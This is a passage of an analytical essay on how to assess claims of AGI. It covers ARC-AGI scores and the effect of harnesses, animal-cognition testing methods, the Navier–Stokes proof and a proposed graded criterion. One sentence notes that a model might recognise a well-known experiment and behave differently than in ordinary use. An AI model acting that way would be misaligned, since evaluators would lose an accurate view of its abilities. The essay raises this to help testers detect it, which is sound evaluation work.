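| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out the rule behind a coloured grid from a few examples | About 5% | About 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules and interpret symbols | 24% in the 2025 contest | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
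| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore a game with no instructions, find out its goal and plan how to reach it | 0.26% at launch | 99.9% in September 2026, with an adapter |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the early contest result for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the later one, in which four teams passed 85%. The first version of the benchmark lasted about five years and the third less than six months.

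The 91.25% also undermines one of Fourati's arguments. He supported his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% was close to its ARC-AGI-2 score, which was about 18% for the best version. But percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence. The winning system in 2026 was an entry in a puzzle contest, and presumably it can do very little of what the Hendrycks scorecard covers.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize (2026) summarised the launch results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI, but the 100% is a reference point, and a typical person would score less. About half of the people who completed a level needed more actions than the median, and other people tried the level without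 completing it.

### 62.7% or 99.9%?

GPT-6 Astra's best score on a set of hidden games was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its best score on the same games was 99.9% with an adapter that also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% result. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

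OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports mixed up the two conditions by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score.

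Newer models show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same simple interface. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. That is a questionable requirement for human-level intelligence, because the people who set the baseline had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. Whether to test the model alone or the model with its software depends on the claim.

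### Is an announced successor a moved goalpost?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet gave a more practical rule in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. He wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when we can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

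Under this rule, solving one benchmark is not enough, which fits the foundation's caution that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI. After Astra's result, the foundation also admitted that one of its predictions had failed. It had expected AI systems to still need more actions than people after they learned to finish the games, but with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

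*Summits and Goalposts* argues that the series is progressive in Lakatos's sense, because each version tests a positive account of what AI still lacks. This argument is mostly convincing, because Chollet published his definition years before any system did well, the foundation also tests people, and a system can succeed on each new version.

But announcing that a criterion will change does not make every change fair. If designers look for tasks that current systems do badly, they can nearly always find some. Suppose a generally intelligent system has a 10% chance of failing each test of general intelligence, independently of the others. Designers who try 20 tests have an 88% chance of finding at least one that it fails. Basing the new criterion on that failure is the same mistake as choosing a definition after seeing the results, except that it favours the sceptic.

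Chollet's rule also lacks a stopping point. One easy task that AI cannot do shows that AGI has not arrived, but repeated failure to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists. A usable version would specify who must search, for how long and with what budget before the gap counts as closed. It would also need to allow a few exceptions, as the Marcus–Brundage bet does.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will be a good test of the series. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 and wants it to measure the invention of new ideas. After Astra's result, ARC Prize was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Ordinary people can invent things on a small scale, such as a new rule for a card game, and a benchmark that tested this kind of invention would fit Chollet's rule. If most people fail ARC-AGI-4, it may still be a useful measure of progress, but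 it will not be a test of human-level intelligence.

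## What carries over from animals to machines?

AI researchers have to work out what a score on a benchmark or scorecard shows about a system. Animal researchers have faced the same problem for more than a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from animal research, because a test designed for people can make a machine seem more or less capable than it is.

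### Performance and competence

Competence is a subject's ability, and performance is what the subject does on a particular test. The two can differ because every test makes incidental demands. In an early test of whether dogs understand that hidden objects still exist, an experimenter used a container to move a reward behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research suggested that the container had distracted them, and dogs did better on other tests of the same ability.

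Voudouris and colleagues think that language models' mistakes in arithmetic are often of this kind. A model reads text in chunks called tokens, not one character at a time, and a common number such as 100 is a single token. This makes a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 harder, because the tokens may not line up as digits in columns do. Models do much better when researchers change how the digits are grouped.

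A subject can also give right answers without having the ability being tested. Melanie Mitchell's six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* cover both problems. She advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations, vary the questions, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures.

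Her own group found both kinds of error in one experiment. The group gave three AI models simple grid puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours in the text version. Counting correct grids therefore overstated what the models had understood. When the models saw the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions, so the same count understated their reasoning.

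*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which error has occurred. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move first, it averaged 27.8, about as much as people did. The better prompt seems to have revealed a hidden competence.

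But the same prompt raised the earnings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though Gemini's predictions were significantly worse than guessing. So a player could earn more without understanding its opponent any better. The researchers therefore also compared each player's sequence of choices with several possible strategies. People's choices best fitted a strategy that accounts for how one's own moves will influence the opponent. This comparison is a kind of signature test, and it is better evidence about reasoning than earnings.

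### A test for pigeons

In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) borrowed a whole experiment on transitive inference from animal research. Transitive inference means working out that A is greater than C from the facts that A is greater than B and B is greater than C. Researchers have tested it in animals from rats to wasps.

The team tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In the easier versions, a prompt gave the order of neighbouring items in a list of seven, and the model had to compare other pairs. In the hardest version, adapted from animal experiments, the prompt did not state any order. The model saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. The first word in the hidden order was always correct and the last was always wrong. After 60 trials, the model had to choose between words it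 had not seen together, taken from the middle of the order.

| Version | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals listed from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals listed in the wrong order of size | 78% |
| Neutral words, learned by trial and error | 40%, roughly chance |

Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. The drop in its score is good evidence that its success depended on the wording, but two of the comparisons are harder to interpret. A person told that a mouse is bigger than an elephant might make mistakes too, and the team reported no human scores. Pigeons and macaques can do the trial-and-error task, but some theories explain their success by associative learning, so GPT-4o may have lacked something pigeons have that isn't reasoning. The model is also more than two years old, so its score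 is weak evidence about current models.

The team suggests a cautious vocabulary for cases like this. Some animal researchers say that meerkats show "functional" teaching, meaning that their behaviour fits the description of teaching but the mechanism behind it is unknown. A model that passes tests about other people's beliefs could likewise be described as having a "functional theory of mind".

### Mazes for machines

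*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena in which an AI agent searches for food. Its tests, adapted from animal research, cover skills such as making detours, using tools and keeping track of hidden objects. For a competition, the organisers published the arena and the types of test but kept the 900 tests secret. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), language models of the time did worse than children in this arena and never beat the ten best competition entries, though those entries had been trained in it.

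Researchers can also use the arena to test their own methods on agents with known abilities, which they can't build with animals. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes 30 such agents that one team built. "Achilles Heel" agents represented hidden objects as still existing but had some other weakness that could make them fail. "Fraudster" agents lacked this ability but behaved as if they had it. A good scoring method should distinguish the two types.

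*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic experiments on rats and mice into text maps, and AI models had to discover the goal of each from rewards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, one of the leading models tested, succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents.

A control familiar from animal research shows that at least one of these tasks was easier than it seemed. In the Morris water maze, a rodent has to learn the location of a platform it cannot see, just as Clayton and Dickinson's jays had to remember food they could not see or smell. But Bugaud's map marked the "hidden" platform with a symbol, and when he ran a simple path-finding program that heads for any marked goal, it succeeded every time. Opus 4.7 still had to find out that the symbol meant a reward, but after that it did not need to remember where the platform was, so success in this maze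 is not evidence of spatial memory.

The overall comparison with rodents is weaker still. Bugaud tested Opus 4.7 ten times on each task in each of three displays, then counted only the display with the highest score for each task. A system with a true success rate of 80% on every task in every display would score about 90% on average under this rule. The rodent figures came from published studies that used different procedures and had no such advantage.

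Opus 4.7 did greatly outperform the smaller models in a maze with eight arms, four of which contain food. The task is to visit those four without revisiting any. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with 10% of the time for the best of the smaller models and about 70% for rodents. But the models could write themselves notes, which rats cannot. GPT-4.1 scored zero, apparently because it mostly chose to stay where it was. If so, its score is not evidence about its memory, just as a zero would not be for a rat that refused to move.

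### What took the test?

Animal researchers seldom have to ask what counts as part of their subject. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that tools, memory, interface and instructions can all change how capable an AI system appears. When Bugaud varied settings such as how many moves one small model had to plan at once, the model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57%. Some of that range is noise from short runs, but Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by a similar amount. Bugaud concluded that his results describe a model together with its interface.

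OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow raises the same question on a much larger scale. The proof establishes that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, which settles a question mathematicians had asked for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, running on an internal model significantly more capable than Astra.

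People and other software also guided the work. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used the company's coding agent, Codex, to gather the best ideas from each group and share them with the other groups. They also switched to a further trained version of the model, which is a little like changing the animal partway through an experiment. The agents found the proof after 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it.

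| Subject of the claim | What the proof shows about it |
|---|---|
| Astra | It can formalise and check an extremely difficult proof |
| One agent running the internal model | It can contribute to such a proof, but OpenAI did not report what one could do alone |
| The whole group, with its software and human guidance | It can solve a famous open problem |
| OpenAI's models together | They can both find and check such a proof |

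To separate the model's contribution from that of the organisation around it, researchers could give the problem to 10,000 copies of Astra, or give one agent the same total amount of computing. Either test would be expensive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports an estimate of several million dollars for the original effort. A large research institute would be a fairer comparison for such a group than a single person, because an institute's discoveries do not show that any one member could have made them alone.

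### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a rat in a water maze, a language model has probably read about the task, and it may have trained on the exact questions in a published test or on close variants. Memorisation is also a problem in animal research. In one experiment, pigeons that had to match pictures memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures, but learned the general rule when there were up to 768. Adding more questions helps less with a model, because it can memorise far more than a pigeon, so testers need questions that are new or secret.

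The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it can be to rule out a leak. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on closely related problems, and had put their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release. It thinks anonymised data from their sessions is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also says that the proofs differ significantly. A computer has checked the proof, so a leak would not make it wrong, but would reduce the credit that the model deserves for finding it.

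Developers can also raise a score by training a model on similar tasks, as Chollet warned. CheeseBench is public and has a leaderboard, so high scores on it will become harder to interpret. A model might also recognise a well-known experiment and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Testers can check for this by hiding the same problem in a routine request.

Language models also share no ancestry with humans, so Sober's argument that similar behaviour in related species points to a shared mechanism applies to chimpanzees but not to them. Models have learned to imitate human writing, which makes human-sounding answers much weaker evidence of human-like thought. In Rane's study, GPT-4o, like people, pigeons and monkeys, was more accurate when the two items were further apart in the order, but several quite different mechanisms could produce this pattern.

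In other ways, models are much easier to study than animals, because an experimenter can restart a model with no memory of the previous trial. Repeated runs make the result for one model more precise, but they do not add subjects. Sohail and colleagues count 2,099 model "participants", all from four model families. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* treats repeated runs as one individual, which is the better choice for a claim about models in general.

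Researchers can also measure more than a model's answers. Mitchell describes a 2024 study in which Hu and Frank examined the probabilities that small language models gave to sentences. These probabilities distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the models did badly when asked to judge the sentences. Researchers who wanted to know whether the chimpanzee Nim had grammar had no comparable measure.

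### Is generality one thing?

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) argues that cognitive abilities do not always come together, and that there is no "one cognition" on which to rank species. This makes general intelligence harder to test for, because an animal's results on a few tests may not predict its other abilities. New Caledonian crows make sophisticated tools but do not seem especially good at learning from one another. Wolves can use causal clues to find hidden food better than dogs can, while dogs communicate unusually well with people. Pigeons even outdo people at the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle in which switching to another door after the host opens a losing one improves the chance of winning.

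Some of this evidence has weakened since the review, which lists following a pointing finger among dogs' special skills. The large ManyDogs study later found that dogs barely did better than chance at this. The argument is also about differences between species, so it is compatible with a general factor within a species, such as the one that links people's scores on different tests. For example, dogs as a species could be better at tasks involving people than at physical problems, while some dogs are better than others at both.

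AI models show a similar mixture. As developers improve the models, their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores on the Hendrycks scorecard went up and none went down. A statistical analysis of many such models would probably find a general factor, but that would not show that one ability produces all the scores. Suppose half of the variation in each of two scores comes from the scale of training, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The scores would have a correlation of 0.5, even if neither of the abilities they measure helped with the other.

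A general factor can also hide a gap that all the models share. If every model in an analysis scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the memory scores could not correlate with any others, and the analysis would not show that the models lacked this ability.

A pattern found in one kind of system also may not hold in another. In Bugaud's tests, a simple program that learns from rewards pressed the correct lever 98% of the time and always avoided a shock, but it failed every spatial maze. A general factor among today's language models might be a good guide to the next model from the same developer but a poor guide to a system built differently. Researchers could test this by using a new model's existing scores to predict its result on a benchmark it hasn't yet been tested on.

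## Which practices guard against both errors?

A system's scores on some tasks are an uncertain guide to its other abilities, so people arguing about its general intelligence have a lot of freedom in choosing their evidence. The practices in the table reduce that freedom. Some mainly prevent people from crediting a system with abilities it lacks, and others also help prevent them from overlooking abilities it has.

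| Practice | Error it limits | Supporting case | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold and date it | Both, by making later changes visible | Marcus could point to a list of tasks almost two years older than Astra | A bad threshold stays bad, like the demand for "bug-free" code |
| Name the people it binds | Both, if believers and sceptics sign | Povinelli rejected a kind of test he had once proposed, and readers could check | Nobody else has to accept the result |
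| Agree what each result would mean | Both | Toddlers did the opposite of what researchers predicted, and nobody had said what that would mean | Negotiation is slow, and some results will still be a surprise |
| Test people under the same conditions | Both | Students overtook a chimpanzee once they had equivalent training | Researchers must recruit and pay people |
| Fix the subject and its harness | False credits | Astra's best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | A poor harness can hide an ability |
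| Use unseen items | False credits | Pigeons memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures | Somebody must keep writing new items |
| Look for signature errors and transfer | Mainly false credits | Hans tapped 20 instead of 13 when his questioner stayed bent over | Somebody must first work out what each explanation predicts |
| Grade the verdict | Both | Researchers graded the evidence that octopuses and crabs have feelings | Contracts and laws often need a yes or no |
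| Appoint an independent adjudicator | Both | An expert panel meant that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone | A panel costs money, and is useless if nobody can bring it a case |
| Publish a rule for revisions | Both | Kapor and Kurzweil listed the only acceptable reasons for changing their bet | One side can block a sensible change |
| Set an expiry date | Both | A forecasting question still depends on a chatbot contest that no longer runs | Results from different periods are harder to compare |

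Testing people probably does the most to prevent both errors. It reveals whether most people would fail the test, and whether a machine won only because it had more practice or better tools. It can also cost more than testing the machine. ARC Prize paid people $115 for each 90-minute session of its puzzle games, plus $5 for every game they completed. If each of its roughly 500 participants attended one session, it paid them about $57,500 before bonuses, more than twice the cost of Astra's 62.7% run.

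Fixing the harness means recording its settings as well as its name. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. It scored higher with no reasoning effort than with a little.

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve conditions that he thinks any generally intelligent system must meet, and he publishes a test for each rather than keeping it secret. He argues that one failure rules a system out, but that a pass is meaningful only if the developers did not know the tests. This approach guards well against crediting systems with intelligence they lack, but it could easily miss real abilities. For example, his first condition is that every copy of a system starts out identical, a condition that human babies don't meet.

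### Grading the evidence for feelings in octopuses and crabs

The best worked example of a graded verdict comes from animal welfare. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) advised the UK government on whether welfare law should cover two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (including octopuses and squid) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters and shrimps). They defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, concentrated on pain and distress, and drew on over 300 studies. For each of eight criteria, they stated how confident they were that the animals met it.

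| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Has receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
| Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high |
| Has nerves connecting the two | High | Low |
| Responds differently to harm when painkillers or similar chemicals are at work | High | Very high |
| Weighs harm against possible rewards | Medium | Low |
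| Protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound | Very high | Very high |
| Learns to associate other things with harm, or finds new ways to avoid it | Very high | High |
| Seeks out painkillers when injured | High | Very low |
| **Criteria met with high or very high confidence** | **7** | **5** |

Meeting seven or eight criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some. If an animal met one or none, its sentience was considered unknown or unlikely. Under the resulting recommendations for welfare law, animals that met five criteria should count as sentient, while protection "may still be reasonable" for those that met three or four.

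"Low confidence" always meant that positive evidence was lacking. The team was not confident that any group of animals had failed any criterion. A scorecard for AI needs the same distinction between failing a criterion and not having been tested on it.

The team also tested its list on animals about which there is little dispute. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any. This is an easy way to check whether criteria are too strict or too lenient, but few proposals for AGI include such a check.

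The list revised an influential one from 1991. One of the old criteria was having opioid receptors, which the team broadened because other chemicals might regulate pain in invertebrates. The team made other criteria stricter, including one that an animal could meet by showing a lasting response to harm, because even animals without a central nervous system can do that. The reasons for these changes did not depend on what studies of crabs had found.

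The scheme has weaknesses too. It counts the criteria equally, although the team says they are not equally important. An animal could reach "substantial evidence" by meeting only the first three, which all concern anatomy. In a foreword, Nicola Clayton, who ran the scrub-jay experiments, writes that simple learning could occur without sentience, whereas seeking out painkillers would be convincing by itself. She also asks whether some criteria, such as the two about painkillers, tend to be met together.

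How much the criteria overlap greatly affects the result. Suppose a sentient animal is three times as likely to meet each criterion as one that is not. Meeting five independent criteria would raise a 10% probability of sentience to 96%. If the five overlapped so much that they provided only as much evidence as two, meeting them would raise it to 50%. AI benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing have the same problem.

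The same people chose the criteria and graded the animals, and most of the evidence already existed when they did so. Other philosophers have disagreed over how many indicators a welfare policy should require.

The team recommended protecting all animals in both groups, including nautiluses and one group of farmed shrimps that met a single criterion. It argued that the law already protects every mammal, although much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. In November 2021 the government announced that it would extend welfare protections to both groups. The London School of Economics, where Birch works, credits this change to his project. Refractor reports that the government amended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to include them, and the bill became law in 2022.

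The team graded nautiluses "unknown" but still recommended protecting them. Separating the grade from the recommendation let the team act cautiously without exaggerating the evidence. When there is partial evidence that an AI system has general ability, a government could likewise impose safety rules on it without declaring it AGI.

### A model criterion

A criterion for general capability could combine all these practices. The numbers below are examples, and people could reasonably choose others.

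1. The claim is that this system performs within the normal range of adults across most cognitive work done at a computer. It does not cover physical work, expert work or consciousness.
2. The subject is one version of one model with fixed tools, memory, reasoning effort and budget. The developer records these before testing and publishes every attempt.
3. There are ten domains, including reasoning and learning something new over several days. Outside writers produce new tasks after the developer has frozen the system.
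4. Two hundred adults with at least a secondary education do the same tasks, with the same tools and time.
5. The system passes a domain if it reaches a score that 90% of these adults reach.
6. A third of the tasks in each domain are altered versions of the others that need the same ability. If the system's score falls on these by 15 percentage points more than people's scores do, the domain is unresolved.
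7. Eight passes, including reasoning and learning, are strong evidence for the claim. Five or more passes that fall short of this are partial evidence, and fewer than five are weak evidence. If unresolved or untested domains could change the grade, the verdict is "open".
8. The developer chooses one adjudicator, the sceptics who sign choose another, and those two choose a third. Anyone may bring them a case.
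9. Everyone who signs agrees that a result of "strong" is eight times as likely from a system that fits the claim as from one that does not. A lower grade is four times as likely from one that does not.
10. The adjudicators may regrade a result only if someone shows that there was a shortcut or a fault in the test. They must publish their reasons and arrange new tasks within 90 days. Any other change applies only to systems tested later.
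11. The criterion expires after two years, but the results stay on record.

About 78% of adults would get "strong" if the domains were unrelated, and 90% would if the same adults passed every domain. A system with a 50% chance of passing each domain would get "strong" about 4% of the time. The signatories might assume 10% instead, to allow for shortcuts nobody has noticed, and that assumption gives roughly the "eight times" and "four times" figures.

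After a "strong" result, a sceptic who started at 5% should move to about 30%, and a believer who started at 50% should move to 89%. They would still disagree, but neither could dismiss the result.

### A pass by a shortcut

Suppose System A passes nine domains. Two months later, a critic discovers that the task writers used an AI assistant to polish their multiple-choice answers, and that this usually made the correct answer the longest. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 70% right in three domains, including learning. The altered tasks did not reveal this problem because the writers had polished them in the same way.

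The critic has demonstrated a shortcut, so the adjudicators may regrade the result. They mark the three domains as unresolved, which leaves six clear passes and changes the verdict from "strong" to "open". System A then gets new tasks in those domains. If it passes learning and at least one of the others, the verdict returns to "strong".

Meanwhile, the original pass is much weaker evidence. If the shortcut would let 60% of systems that do not fit the claim score "strong", the sceptic's estimate should fall back to about 6% and the believer's to about 56%. It would be a mistake to lower either estimate below its starting point, because a worthless pass is not evidence that the ability is missing. Carl Stumpf made a similar mistake about Hans the horse.

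The critic could not have got the same regrade by saying only that the system "might have cheated". The critic also could not add an eleventh domain, but could fairly propose one for the next version.

### A near miss caused by the harness

System B passes seven domains, including reasoning and learning, and narrowly fails long projects. The logs show that in 12 of its 20 project tasks, the harness deleted the oldest messages, including the instructions, to save space. On the other eight tasks, System B did well enough to pass. The people in the study could reread their instructions at any time.

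Because the harness deleted instructions, the test did not meet the rule about equal conditions, and the adjudicators mark the domain as unresolved. An eighth pass would change the grade, so they record the verdict as "open" rather than "partial". They then repair the harness and run new tasks in every affected domain, including any that System B passed. Retesting only the failures would favor System B, because it could reverse unlucky failures but not lucky passes.

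The developer should not get unlimited attempts either. A system with a 50% chance of passing a domain on each attempt has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and an 87.5% chance in three.

The answer would be different if the harness had kept everything available and System B had failed to look up the instructions. That would be a weakness of the system, and the result should stand. The developer could still enter the same model with different software, but the combination would count as a new subject and need new tasks in all ten domains.

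### Can any test settle a contested concept?

Some critics think no criterion can settle whether a system is AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that people define AGI differently partly because they want different things from AI. Using one word for all these goals creates an "illusion of consensus". OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work, which someone could reasonably reject as the wrong measure.

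*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects on mathematical grounds that a system can be general only relative to some range of tasks, and that no sufficiently complex system could reliably certify itself as AGI. The first point is a good reason to list the tasks. The second is less of a problem for outside examiners, who need only good evidence, just as a driving examiner does not have to prove that a candidate will never crash.

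Psychologists have a definition of general intelligence, based on the general factor in people's test scores, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about AI has largely ignored it. But this definition doesn't settle whether AI models have general intelligence, because they could show a general factor even if they all lacked the same ability.

A better reply is that evidence cannot tell people which definition to adopt, but it can show whether a system meets a definition that someone has declared. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones turns this idea into a framework for judging claims about AGI. He rates a definition low, partial or high on five questions:

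- Can independent evaluators turn it into a test?
- Does it require breadth, without letting anyone choose convenient tasks later?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the comparison, such as which humans the system must match?
- Does it keep the same meaning over time?

OpenAI's charter is rated "partial" on all five questions. The Hendrycks definition is rated "high" for testability, breadth and comparison, and "partial" for the other two. The ratings are not added up. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the rule.

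Aguilera Briones then examines an invented but familiar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could succeed only under a definition based on performance at chosen tasks. It failed under the Hendrycks definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires the whole range of abilities. The evidence was insufficient to decide the claim under an economic definition. He concludes that the claim is not necessarily false, but that nobody can judge it until its supporters choose a definition.

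Someone might object that the stricter definitions set the wrong standard. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument for choosing another definition, provided people make it openly and disclose their interests. Some of his evidence, such as the low scores on ARC-AGI-2, is already out of date, but his method is still useful. Brockman's remarks in September could not be included in the comparison because he gave no measurable definition.

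The framework has limits, which its author admits. He chose and rated all the definitions himself, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. His test for stability over time also favours revisions that apply only to future results, which is too strict when someone discovers a shortcut. Pfungst's explanation of Hans, for example, had to change what people concluded from the horse's earlier successes.

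### Is the term worth keeping?

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She compares it to a fuzzy cloud, useful for pointing in a general direction from far away but useless once you are inside it. When AI could do only narrow tasks, the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Now AI is far better at some things than at others, so it could meet one definition years before it meets another that once sounded similar.

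She would replace the term with more specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as people do, or could survive without human help. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want several specific goals instead of one.

Toner is right about the term "AGI", and the model criterion does not use it. But without the term, we still have to decide when the thing it described has happened. Testing a claim of "AI that adapts as well as people do" requires tasks, a human comparison and an adjudicator, just as testing a claim of AGI does. It would also be odd to let a company build expectations around a term for years and then excuse it from explaining what the term meant. When someone says that AGI has arrived, the most useful response is to ask which definition they mean and when they adopted it.

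The blurring that Toner describes is also a reason to write criteria early. While AI is far from meeting any of the definitions, people cannot easily tell which one will favour their side. Once AI meets some and not others, everyone can see what each choice would imply.

Some ambiguity will remain. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that breadth and ability are both continuous, so any line between AGI and lesser systems is arbitrary, though human level is a natural place to draw one. An arbitrary line can still be clear. Voting ages are arbitrary, but people rarely argue about whether someone has turned 18. The harm comes from treating a system just above the line as completely different from one just below it, so a report should include the score in each domain as well as the grade.

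### How can a criterion stay fresh without getting harder?

Any fixed test will eventually become a poor one, because developers learn what it rewards and the questions leak or become familiar. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that benchmarks like ARC do more good than harm, because media attention encourages researchers to chase the top score. Faisal reports that the winning solutions to ARC-AGI-2 are now open source, and that reaching 85% ended that format of the contest.

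A criterion can last longer if it keeps the claim separate from the questions used to test it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a collection of tasks instead of particular datasets, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. But each new set of questions may be harder than the last, even if nobody intends it, because the question writers know what current systems can do.

Examiners could prevent this by keeping some of the old tasks secret and giving them to a new group of people along with the new tasks. They would then set the new pass mark so that people who just reach the old mark also just reach the new one. The results on the old tasks would also show whether people had changed. If adults in 2030 do worse on those tasks because they are used to having AI do such work, the examiners should not lower the mark. Otherwise, a system could become "human-level" without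 getting any better.
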